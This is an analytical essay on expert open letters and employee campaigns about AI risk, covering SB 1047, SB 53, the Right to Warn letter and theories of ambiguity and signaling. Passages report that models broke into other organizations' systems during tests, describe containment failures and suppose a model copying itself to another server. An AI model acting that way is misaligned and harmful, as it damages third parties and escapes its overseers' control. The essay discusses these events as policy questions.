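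GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* lists 13 measures in its summary. For example, companies would have to report how much of their research AI is doing and carry out that research on isolated networks. Governments would limit how fast capabilities grow and prepare international agreements to slow progress if needed. Strikingly, OpenAI's chief scientist put his name to such a speed limit. But the summary introduces each group of measures with "such as" and gives no number for the limit, so a coauthor could support the priorities without wanting every measure. The 13 measures are close to the long list that Dan Hendrycks kept out of the 2023 statement.

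The October letter is much narrower. Four companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests or evaluations. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said he and his colleagues drafted the letter after talking to people in both AI and computer security (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). They asked for "strong sandboxing", meaning sealed test environments, and, in the short term, for developers to disconnect models capable of cyberattacks from the internet (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*).

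The signers also want developers to report to an international body every security incident involving a containment failure, and the body would eventually make each incident public. CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026) reported that they considered this necessary for learning and accountability. An inspector could easily check whether a company had unplugged a model, but somebody would still have to decide which models count as capable of cyberattacks.

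### Does detail divide experts?

This table compares how the groups wrote their texts and how much they asked for.

| Text | How the group wrote it | Names | An exact demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Managing extreme AI risks", 2023–24 | Coauthored paper | 25 | A third of AI R&D budgets for safety and ethics |
| Oxford, 2023 | Invited meeting | 20 | The same third |
| Beijing, 2024 | Invited meeting | 25 | No AI that copies itself autonomously |
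| Venice, 2024 | Invited meeting | Over 30 | Model registration in every state |
| Singapore, 2025 | Conference | Over 100 | None |
| Evaluators letter, Sep 2026 | Letter from a coalition | Over 100 | No payment that depends on findings |
| Intelligence explosion paper, Sep 2026 | Coauthored paper | Over 20 | AI research on isolated networks |
| Containment letter, Oct 2026 | Letter drafted after talks in two fields | About 400 | No internet connection for models capable of cyberattacks |

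The number of names on a text depends more on the type of text than on how specific it is. Papers and invited meetings produce short lists because everyone listed has to help write the text or at least attend the meeting. The October letter makes some of the most specific demands and has the longest list.

Its subject probably helped, because the break-ins had already happened and the signers did not have to agree about extinction or whether AI will ever exceed human intelligence. Yann LeCun, who did not sign, has argued that such incidents are mainly engineering failures, according to Reuters. Someone who holds that view could still support better containment, since that is an engineering solution.

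These lists can't show how many experts rejected a text. They also overlap a lot: eight of the 25 people who wrote "Managing extreme AI risks" signed the Venice statement, and Hinton signed all three of the autumn texts. Similar proposals may keep appearing because many of the same people keep writing them. The survey of safety practices by Schuett and colleagues is better evidence because it recorded disagreement and found little. However, its questions were fairly abstract, and most of the experts surveyed were already working on AI safety or governance.

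Scientists' agreement seems to depend more on what a clause would stop people from doing than on how detailed it is. They repeatedly propose audits, incident reports, registration and tests, which mostly give outsiders more information. When they propose stopping development, they usually attach a condition, such as a dangerous capability or a failure to meet safety standards. None of these texts calls for an immediate halt to all frontier training, an issue that openly divided the signers of the July 2026 petition. Organizers are right to worry about some details, but an exact rule on who may pay an evaluator would probably drive away fewer experts than a vague call to stop.

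### Which proposals did anyone adopt?

The if-then commitments were the proposal that companies adopted most readily. Anthropic had published such a policy in September 2023, a month before the first version of "Managing extreme AI risks", so the scientists were partly endorsing an existing idea. On 21 May 2024, the day after the Science version appeared, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what they would do if a model reached them. The companies set their own thresholds and faced no penalty for breaking their promises. The scientists wanted independent scrutiny of the commitments and saw them as a stopgap until governments passed laws.

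Some of the proposals to give governments more information became law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. A California law signed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. The scientists deserve only part of the credit, because campaigners and legislators had been working on similar rules for years.

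Independent audits may be next. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reported that California and dozens of countries want to make them mandatory. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supported the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would have outside experts judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits.

The more demanding proposals have had less success. No government or leading company appears to have adopted the one-third rule. "Bare Minimum Mitigations" notes that government institutes in Britain and the United States evaluate whether models can carry out AI research autonomously. But companies are still working to automate that research, and no treaty forbids it.

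There is also no international body like the one the scientists asked for in Venice and again in October 2026. Shortly before the October letter, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and the release of models, and include a system for reporting incidents.

Four days before the October letter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Two days later, the Trump administration lifted its block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. That restored some outside testing, but the episode also showed that a single government could cut off such access, which is harder when an international agreement guarantees it.

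## Why do employees of AI companies ask for narrow changes?

Employees may learn that a safety test went badly months before anyone else, because outside testers can study an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees asked for tools to slow AI development, but employees had asked for much less in earlier letters. In June 2024, a small group asked for the freedom to warn people about AI. That September, a larger group backed one California bill, and in early 2026 employees of two companies asked their leaders to refuse two military uses of AI.

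### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to press departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. People who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The practice seems to go back to 2017, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by AIWI, an organization that advises AI whistleblowers.

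Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the company's exit agreement when he resigned in April 2024. He wrote online that he wanted to remain free to criticize OpenAI, though "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet". On 17 May, Vox published the agreement's terms. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision for doing so. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the provision. OpenAI promised not to take back vested equity, to drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement, and to release former employees from the ban unless the ban was mutual.

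### The four principles

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter published on 4 June, asks AI companies to commit to four principles, each dealing with a different kind of information. Thirteen current and former employees signed it, and one of them, William Saunders, explained the principles in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*.

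| What the company would do | Information concerned | Who could hear it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not forbid risk-related criticism, or punish it by withholding vested equity | Public facts and personal opinions | Anyone |
| Provide a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns | Confidential information | The board, regulators and an independent expert organization |
| Support a culture of open criticism | Confidential information, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | The same people and the public |
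| Not retaliate against people who go public after other processes have failed | Any confidential information related to the concern | The public |

The signers accept that employees should try the anonymous process before going public. But until a company has an adequate process, they want employees to remain free to take their concerns straight to the public.

Eleven of the 13 signers had worked at OpenAI, and four still did. Those four signed anonymously, as did two former employees. Of the seven named signers, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at one of the companies the group came from. Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

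### Why ask about speech?

The signers argue that companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments about them. They write that until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable". Whistleblower protections gave those employees little help, because they mostly cover reports of illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

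*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose own evaluation finds that users can trick its new model into planning devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misrepresents the test results and releases the model. It isn't clear that the company has broken any law, so an employee fired for telling a government agency might have no legal remedy.

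The group did not ask OpenAI to slow down, even though Kokotajlo, one of the organizers, told The New York Times that the company was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. The letter suggests one reason. The signers hope that scientists, policymakers and the public can help reduce the risks, and those people first need to know what the companies know.

Another advantage is that people can want the freedom to speak without agreeing on what to say. Kokotajlo gave up his equity before he had decided what to say. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented the group for free, compared a right to warn to fire alarms in schools, which parents can support whether or not they think a fire is likely.

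The letter also named companies that could grant its requests without waiting for a treaty or for one another. Saunders wrote that the principles would need more detail, but that employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company was broadly respecting them. The ban on gagging agreements is the easiest to check, since anyone with a copy of a contract can read it. The culture of open criticism is much harder to check. Saunders imagines a company that invites employees to post about their safety work, "warts and all", then quietly reprimands anyone who posts something negative. To outsiders, that company's safety work would appear to be going well.

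### What companies and legislators granted

Companies have done the most about gagging agreements, but the letter probably did little to cause the first changes. OpenAI had made its promises in May, after Kokotajlo's refusal and Vox's reporting. Anthropic said it had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements since 1 June, three days before the letter.

Other companies have done less. The Future of Life Institute now scores AI companies on whether they make clear that their agreements don't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. In the scores AIWI reported in January 2026, Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google each got 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got 0.

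OpenAI's spokesperson answered the letter's request for anonymous reporting by pointing to a hotline the company had opened in April 2024. That October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and in January 2026 it was still the only major AI company to have published its policy in full. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may go to government agencies. AIWI doubts that the promise is legally binding and finds it unclear how independent the process is of the company's lawyers and executives. The signers had wanted reports to also reach an independent organization, so that nobody had to trust the company to handle them.

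The letter had a clearer influence on legislators. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection began its analysis of SB 1047, written the same month, by quoting it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI policy, said in Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* that the letter drew political interest "pretty much immediately", including from the Republican senator Chuck Grassley.

California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on safety frameworks and incident reports, protects employees who warn of a danger only if the danger is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

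Grassley had introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act that May. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Companies could not make employees sign these rights away. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. In August the amendment had still not received a vote.

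Sayidali and colleagues apply the current rules to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had seen the danger beforehand and warned the government.

The bill's supporters include people who oppose most other AI regulation. The bill would only bar companies from punishing whistleblowers. Bullock and Arnold point out that it would not stop a company from releasing anything or require any safety procedure. Dean Ball, who later opposed the prohibition on superintelligence, reacted favorably to the whistleblower protections in SB 53. Jay Obernolte, the federal bill's House sponsor, had led an effort to stop states from regulating AI.

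Neither Congress nor the companies have gone as far as the letter's last principle. The federal bill protects reports to officials and within the company, but not disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups. In July 2026 AIWI recommended protecting public disclosure too, if other reporting has failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. Bullock and Arnold see a reason for the limit, because under a very broad law a disgruntled employee could give technical secrets to a competitor. Somebody would also have to judge whether other reporting had failed. Saunders suggests that if the company has not said within 30 days how it will address a concern, the employee can talk to a reporter and reveal as little confidential information as possible. That would settle cases where the company ignores a report, but not cases where the employee thinks its reply is inadequate.

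### Backing a bill their employers opposed

On 9 September 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, the California AI safety bill. They warned that the most powerful models might soon help people obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They also wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards, as quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Employees were especially well placed to make the second claim, since many knew how companies tested models.

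Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signers, and Axios counted about 120. The signers included Hinton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Anthropic cofounder Chris Olah and xAI's head of legal. Thirty-seven worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed with its author that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he convened a group of experts to recommend another approach. Their report, which referred to the Right to Warn letter, led to SB 53.

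SB 1047 included whistleblower protections and requirements for testing and safeguards. The companies fought the bill hard, but The Markup (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the whistleblower protections in their long letters to lawmakers. A year later the protections became law in SB 53, while the more demanding parts of SB 1047 did not. This suggests that the narrower demand succeeded partly because it placed little burden on the companies.

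### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models in classified operations. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked the leaders of both companies to "stand together" and keep refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance or "autonomously killing people without human oversight" (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The signers thought the government was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in. A joint letter could reduce that fear by showing each company's leaders that employees at the other also wanted to refuse.

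The letter had more than 200 signatures by 27 February (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026) and nearly 900 by 10 March (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees separately asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits.

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February, while people were still signing the letter. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and other AI companies continued to pursue military contracts, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. In March, employees of rival companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's legal challenge, and OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the dispute.

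The demand was specific, and Google's and OpenAI's leaders could grant it. But outsiders would struggle to check whether a company had stayed within either limit in a classified operation. Officials and the company's employees would be the most likely to know, and they would need a safe way to report a violation.

### Few signers, and little about the larger risk

The Right to Warn letter had only 13 signers, but its list of demands can't be the main reason the number was so low. Under the strict clause model, if people had a 90% chance of accepting each of its four principles, about 656 of 1,000 would accept all four. Narrow demands can also attract many more signers, as the military letter's did. OpenAI's role in each dispute may have mattered more.

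| Letter | Signers working at OpenAI | OpenAI's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | 4, all anonymous | Main target of the criticism |
| SB 1047, September 2024 | 15 | Opposed the bill |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | 93 | Reached its own deal with the Pentagon |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 350 | Endorsed the petition |

The February figure comes from WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* and may include some former staff. OpenAI grew a lot over these two years, and concern about AI probably grew too. Still, OpenAI's employees signed in the largest numbers when the company agreed with them.

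Narrow requests may also leave readers unsure what the employees fear. The Right to Warn signers mention human extinction once, at the end of a list that starts with inequality, and don't say how likely it is. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers not to expect "jaw-dropping allegations". It found that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint to The New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this.

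One reply is that the signers could not reveal much because they were still asking for permission to share confidential information. Kokotajlo had avoided the exit agreement, but he was still bound by the confidentiality promises he made when he joined OpenAI. But readers could not tell whether the signers were withholding something alarming or had little more to say.

The later letters said even less about extinction. In the passages Axios quoted, the SB 1047 signers warned of weapons and cyberattacks, and the demand in "We Will Not Be Divided" was about what governments might do with AI that worked as intended.

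Some Right to Warn signers made their larger concerns public separately. Saunders told the US Senate in September 2024 that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. A year later, Kokotajlo signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

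## How can people who disagree sign the same text, and what happens when it must be applied?

The people who signed the Right to Warn letter agreed on four protections for employees without settling how dangerous AI is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized" because people accept the same conclusion, or the same words, for different reasons. He developed the idea to explain how people with opposing philosophies settle legal disputes.

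### Agreeing on the principle or on the case

Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes two kinds of agreement. People can agree on an abstract principle, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about whom it protects. He thinks people need such agreements to write a constitution. They can also agree on a particular practice without agreeing on the principle behind it, which helps them live under the constitution afterwards.

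The 2023 extinction statement is an agreement on a principle, and its signers could still disagree about every law that might reduce the risk. The October 2026 containment letter is closer to an agreement on a specific case. Someone who fears criminal hackers and someone who fears an AI takeover can both want to disconnect a model from the internet if it is capable of cyberattacks.

People who agree on a principle tend to disagree when somebody applies it, and agreeing on one case may not help them agree on the next. Suppose the two people who signed the containment letter get the incident reports they asked for, and a model copies itself to another of its developer's servers without doing any damage. One signer might call this a minor bug and the other the most important incident of the year.

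Sunstein's original account, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), emphasized cases. In it, people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. Judges who can't agree on what free speech is for may still agree that the police should not have arrested a certain protester. Sunstein begins his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* with a similar idea from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who believed that people with different ultimate standards often agree about "secondary ends".

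The Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement, did the opposite. It set aside the policies that signatories disputed and stated a more general priority they shared. Judges can't do this because they have to decide the case in front of them, whereas the Center could leave decisions about specific policies to others.

### An agreement between two camps

Two years before the extinction statement, Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed using Sunstein's idea to bring together researchers worried about near-term harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about much more advanced AI. They feared that if the two camps quarreled in public, policymakers would treat them as rival interest groups. They suggested the camps set aside their theoretical dispute wherever it was unlikely to end soon and a practical problem was urgent.

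They suggested subjects including military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing research that people could misuse. They cited as a precedent the scientists who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists agreed closely on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defenses.

Stix and Maas also warned that their proposal could fail if people agreed only that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", when they needed to agree on something as specific as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They called this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", since it would produce no policy and still discourage people from debating principles. They added that even a concrete agreement could be premature if a longer conversation would have led both camps to prefer a different policy.

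The general alliance they hoped for did not form, as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender's public criticism of the pause letter showed. The extinction statement could not take its place, because it named only one camp's main concern and proposed no policy.

Narrower alliances did form around particular bills. Hinton and Bengio supported California's SB 1047, as did several unions, more than 180 artists, the National Organization for Women and a parents' group, according to the sponsors' press release quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. But the old division also helped the bill's opponents. Members of Congress who wanted a veto complained that the bill focused on the most extreme risks and neglected deepfakes and disinformation, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* (2024). So the two camps have cooperated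 on some policies, much as Sunstein would predict, but have not formed the united front that Stix and Maas wanted.

### Ambiguity on purpose

People can also sign the same text because they read it differently. In a 1984 paper, the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that organizations should not always try to be clear. He wrote that strategic ambiguity promotes "unified diversity", in which people pursue a common goal while keeping their own interpretations of it. It also makes change easier, because members can reinterpret an old goal without abandoning it.

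Ambiguity's third effect is to strengthen whatever people already think of the speaker and to protect those in privileged positions. Dan Hendrycks, for example, treated Sam Altman's signature in 2023 as a sincere admission, while Lazar and colleagues suspected self-interest. It is also hard to show that an executive has broken a vague promise.

Vague wording can work in one document and fail in another. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018) studies a cooperative whose bylaws and job descriptions were both ambiguous. The vague bylaws let members reinterpret the organization's goals and make changes it needed to become solvent, but the vague job descriptions made key positions unworkable and led to a crisis. A statement of concern is more like the bylaws, while a law is more like the job descriptions because people need to know what it requires them to do. The ambiguity that Mowshowitz praised in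 "Pacing the Frontier" will therefore be much less useful to whoever writes the rules for a slowdown.

### The least willing party

Drafters who can't or won't use ambiguous wording may have to ask for less. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) describes political scientist Arild Underdal's "law of the least ambitious program" as the claim that the least enthusiastic party tends to limit what countries do together.

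Suppose five parties are negotiating about AI. Each accepts any level of ambition up to a maximum, which ranges from 1 for party A to 5 for party E.

| Level | What the parties would agree to | Who accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Call the risk a priority | A, B, C, D, E |
| 2 | Publish safety plans | B, C, D, E |
| 3 | Let outsiders audit the plans | C, D, E |
| 4 | Require a license for large training runs | D, E |
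| 5 | Stop training larger models | E |

If all five must agree, they get level 1, although four of them would go further. Persuading B, C and D to accept a complete halt would not change this, but the result would rise to level 2 if A accepted it. If a majority can decide, they get level 3.

But if E refuses to sign anything below level 3, as Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter, no text suits everyone. The organizers can get signatures from A, B, C and D at level 1, or from C, D and E at level 3.

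Hovi and Sprinz point out that the law also depends on what happens if talks fail. Underdal assumed that each party would then act alone, but often an earlier agreement stays in force. If the five had already agreed to publish safety plans and could change that agreement only unanimously, A could not force them back to level 1.

Organizers of an open letter don't need unanimity, since they can leave out anyone who refuses to sign. But they may consider some signatures essential. If the Center for AI Safety thought its statement needed the heads of the leading companies, it could say only what the most reluctant of them would sign. A legislature decides by majority, so it can impose rules on companies that object. In California, however, the governor can veto a bill, so Gavin Newsom's consent mattered most in 2024.

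### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) would initially have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million, and expensive modified versions of those models. Lovely (2024) wrote in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that no known model had yet used that much computing power.

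Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have reported safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could have sued them.

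Under the bill, companies would have written their own protocols, so it was at around level 3 in the example. Wiener had weakened it in August, after advice from industry, by removing a penalty for perjury and a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante's *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (2024).

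### How the 2023 signers divided

All the people in this table had signed the sentence about extinction.

| Signers of the 2023 statement | Position on SB 1047 |
| --- | --- |
| Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell | Strong support |
| Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) | The center's lobbying arm cosponsored the bill |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Asked for changes, then cautiously favorable |
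| Kevin Scott, Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) | Microsoft was officially neutral but preferred a national law |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | OpenAI opposed the bill |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Google opposed the bill |

The last three rows give the companies' positions, which individual signers may not have shared. Some of the companies' employees publicly backed the bill. Elon Musk, who had not signed the 2023 statement, also praised the bill.

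*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". It noted that companies would not need a license or permission to train a model and would assess their own risks. Some investors had dismissed the dangers as science fiction, and the letter replied that companies should then have no problem being held accountable for them. This reply is incomplete, because a company that considered a catastrophe impossible would still have to pay for audits and might have to defend itself in court.

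OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported the bill's goal of safe development but that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It argued that federal agencies knew more about weapons and national security, and that different state laws would slow innovation and drive companies out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to having state bodies enforce the bill but did not criticize any of the safety measures.

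On the same day, 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Amodei, who signed the letter, thought federal regulation might be best in theory but did not expect Congress to act in time. His main worry was that the attorney general still had too much power to enforce rules before any harm had occurred. Anthropic disliked such enforcement and had wanted companies to design their own safety plans and share liability if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe. It also called the whistleblower protections "overly expansive".

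Amodei attributed the split among experts to the speed of AI progress, which made some rules urgent but also meant that nobody yet knew which safety methods worked best. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to write the rules now. The 2023 signers had not said when governments should act, which government should do it, or whether it should intervene before or after harm occurs, and these questions later divided them.

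Newsom agreed with the bill's aim but objected to its method. In his veto message he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California might have to act alone. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large ones. The first objection is a reason to regulate more models, and the second is a reason to regulate some uses less. The two are compatible if he wanted rules based on how people use a model, but a developer can't know all the uses of a general-purpose model before training it.

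### Did the sentence help the argument or hide it?

The vague agreement of 2023 may have made the 2024 debate over the bill possible. Many of the bill's opponents accepted its goal but objected to its methods. OpenAI endorsed the goal, and Newsom explicitly disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve". Even the 228 signers of *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* said they were "all for thoughtful regulation". If the heads of the leading companies had never acknowledged the danger, OpenAI could more easily have dismissed it.

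But not everyone had accepted the danger. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, complained that the bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks". Wiener and two leaders of groups that cosponsored the bill told Lovely that they were far more focused on catastrophes well short of extinction. The word "extinction", which had made the 2023 statement famous, may have hurt the bill's supporters in this dispute.

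The other reading is that the sentence hid a conflict. Lovely argued that AI companies had asked for regulation only until somebody tried to regulate them. A legislator who saw Altman's and Hassabis's names in 2023 could reasonably have expected their companies to support a modest safety bill, or at least not to fight one. Altman had publicly threatened to leave Europe over its AI rules in the same month as the statement, a warning sign that the legislator could not have seen from the list of signatures.

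The first reading explains more of what happened. The conflict over regulation predated the statement, and a longer text would probably have revealed it only because the executives would have refused to sign. The argument over SB 1047 was also productive. In his letter, Amodei listed transparency first among the things a law needed. A year later California built SB 53 around transparency, without prescribing standards for companies' safety plans, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In Underdal's terms, legislators had found a level that Newsom would accept, about 2 in the example.

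The second reading is right about the delay, since fifteen months passed between the statement and the August letters. Anthropic thought the bill's supporters had underrated the burden of unnecessary rules "until very late in the process". The sponsors could have found some of these objections earlier by showing the 2023 signers a draft in private.

### When ambiguity becomes deceptive

Signing an ambiguous statement is deceptive when the signer knows that readers will rely on a meaning the signer rejects and lets them do so. If Altman had already decided in 2023 to oppose every binding rule, his signature would have misled people who took it as support for regulation. But he was publicly calling for government licenses for the largest models, a stricter measure than anything in SB 1047, which suggests he had not.

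OpenAI said it opposed a milder bill because the rules should be federal. If that was the reason, we would expect it to support federal rules of similar strength. In its letter, OpenAI named three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. By its own description, one would support the US AI Safety Institute, another would give more people access to research resources, and the third would fund AI education. None of these aims involves requiring developers to test models or write safety plans. OpenAI also pointed to voluntary commitments and to President Biden's executive order. This record makes its explanation less convincing, but it doesn't prove bad faith, since Congress may have offered little else to endorse.

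Organizers can also mislead people by overstating what signers agreed to. The Center for AI Safety would have done this if it had cited the 2023 signatures as support for SB 1047, because the signers had agreed only on a priority and several of their companies opposed the bill. The bill's sponsors instead published a separate list of people and groups who supported it.

Disagreement among signers matters little to readers if it is only over borderline cases, such as whether a rule should cover a model that cost $90 million. It matters much more if it is over the first question a legislator is likely to ask, such as whether a state should require safety tests at all. The Center for AI Safety did not mention in its 2023 preamble that the signers disagreed about remedies. Saying so would probably have lost few signatures, and it would have warned legislators not to read a signature as support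 for a particular remedy.

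## What does a signature reveal about the signer?

Sam Altman gave up almost nothing by signing the 2023 extinction statement, and his signature did not commit OpenAI to supporting any law. A legislator working on SB 1047 a year later would still have wanted to know how much to infer from his signature. Economists and political scientists have theories about when to believe a message that the sender loses nothing by sending, and how much more to believe one that requires a sacrifice.

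### Free messages

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled a well-informed sender who advises a receiver but wants a slightly different outcome. They found that the sender reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies, and that cheap talk can be more informative when the two have more similar preferences.

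Suppose an executive knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 1, while an official knows only that every value is equally likely. The official wants rules as strict as the danger warrants, but the executive wants them 0.1 looser. If the official believed any number she heard, the executive would understate the danger by 0.1, so she can't take exact numbers at face value.

The executive can still credibly send two vaguer messages, "serious" for danger above 0.7 and "manageable" for anything below. On hearing "serious", the official assumes the danger is in the middle of that range and sets the rules at 0.85. On hearing "manageable", she sets them at 0.35. If the danger is exactly 0.7, the executive would like rules at 0.6, which is equally far from both. If it is higher or lower, the true message gets him rules closer to the ones he wants.

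In *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) works through the mirror image of this example. The example gives some support to minimal statements, because officials can sometimes believe a vague warning from a person whose precise estimate they would have to distrust. But if the executive wanted rules 0.25 looser, even the two vague messages would stop working. Wolitzky also describes a possible outcome that game theorists call "babbling", in which officials ignore free messages and senders therefore have no reason to make them truthful.

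### Messages with a price

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a cost can make a message believable. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to get a degree. If the degree is hard enough that only able people think it worthwhile, the employer can infer ability from it, even if the course taught nothing useful. A *costly signal* works because the cost is too high for people who lack the quality it signals.

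Governments have a similar problem when they try to convince each other that they are serious. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to do it. Leaders can *sink costs* by paying now, for example by mobilizing troops, or they can *tie their hands* with a public commitment, so that their own citizens will punish them if they back down. An AI company sinks a cost if it cancels a training run, and ties its hands if it announces that it won't start one before June.

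In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. He acknowledged that real leaders don't always behave this way. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) showed that bluffing becomes possible if one act serves as both kinds of signal, as mobilization does when it costs money and also improves the chance of winning a war.

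Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two types of cost, those the sender pays in installments and those the sender can later recover. In his experiments, all four types could improve credibility when the cost was high. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has applied his list to AI. Its examples include long-term monitoring of AI chips in data centers, which a company pays for in installments, and investment in models whose workings people can understand, a cost the company may eventually recover.

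The signers of the 2023 statement gave up nothing by signing it and made no promise that anyone could later accuse them of breaking. A specific demand can commit a signer to act, but only if the signer has the power to carry it out. If Altman had signed the pause letter in March 2023, journalists writing about its deadline that September would have asked him why OpenAI had or hadn't paused.

Even then the knot may be loose, since Elon Musk signed the pause letter and still launched xAI four months later.

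### How far should a signature move an estimate?

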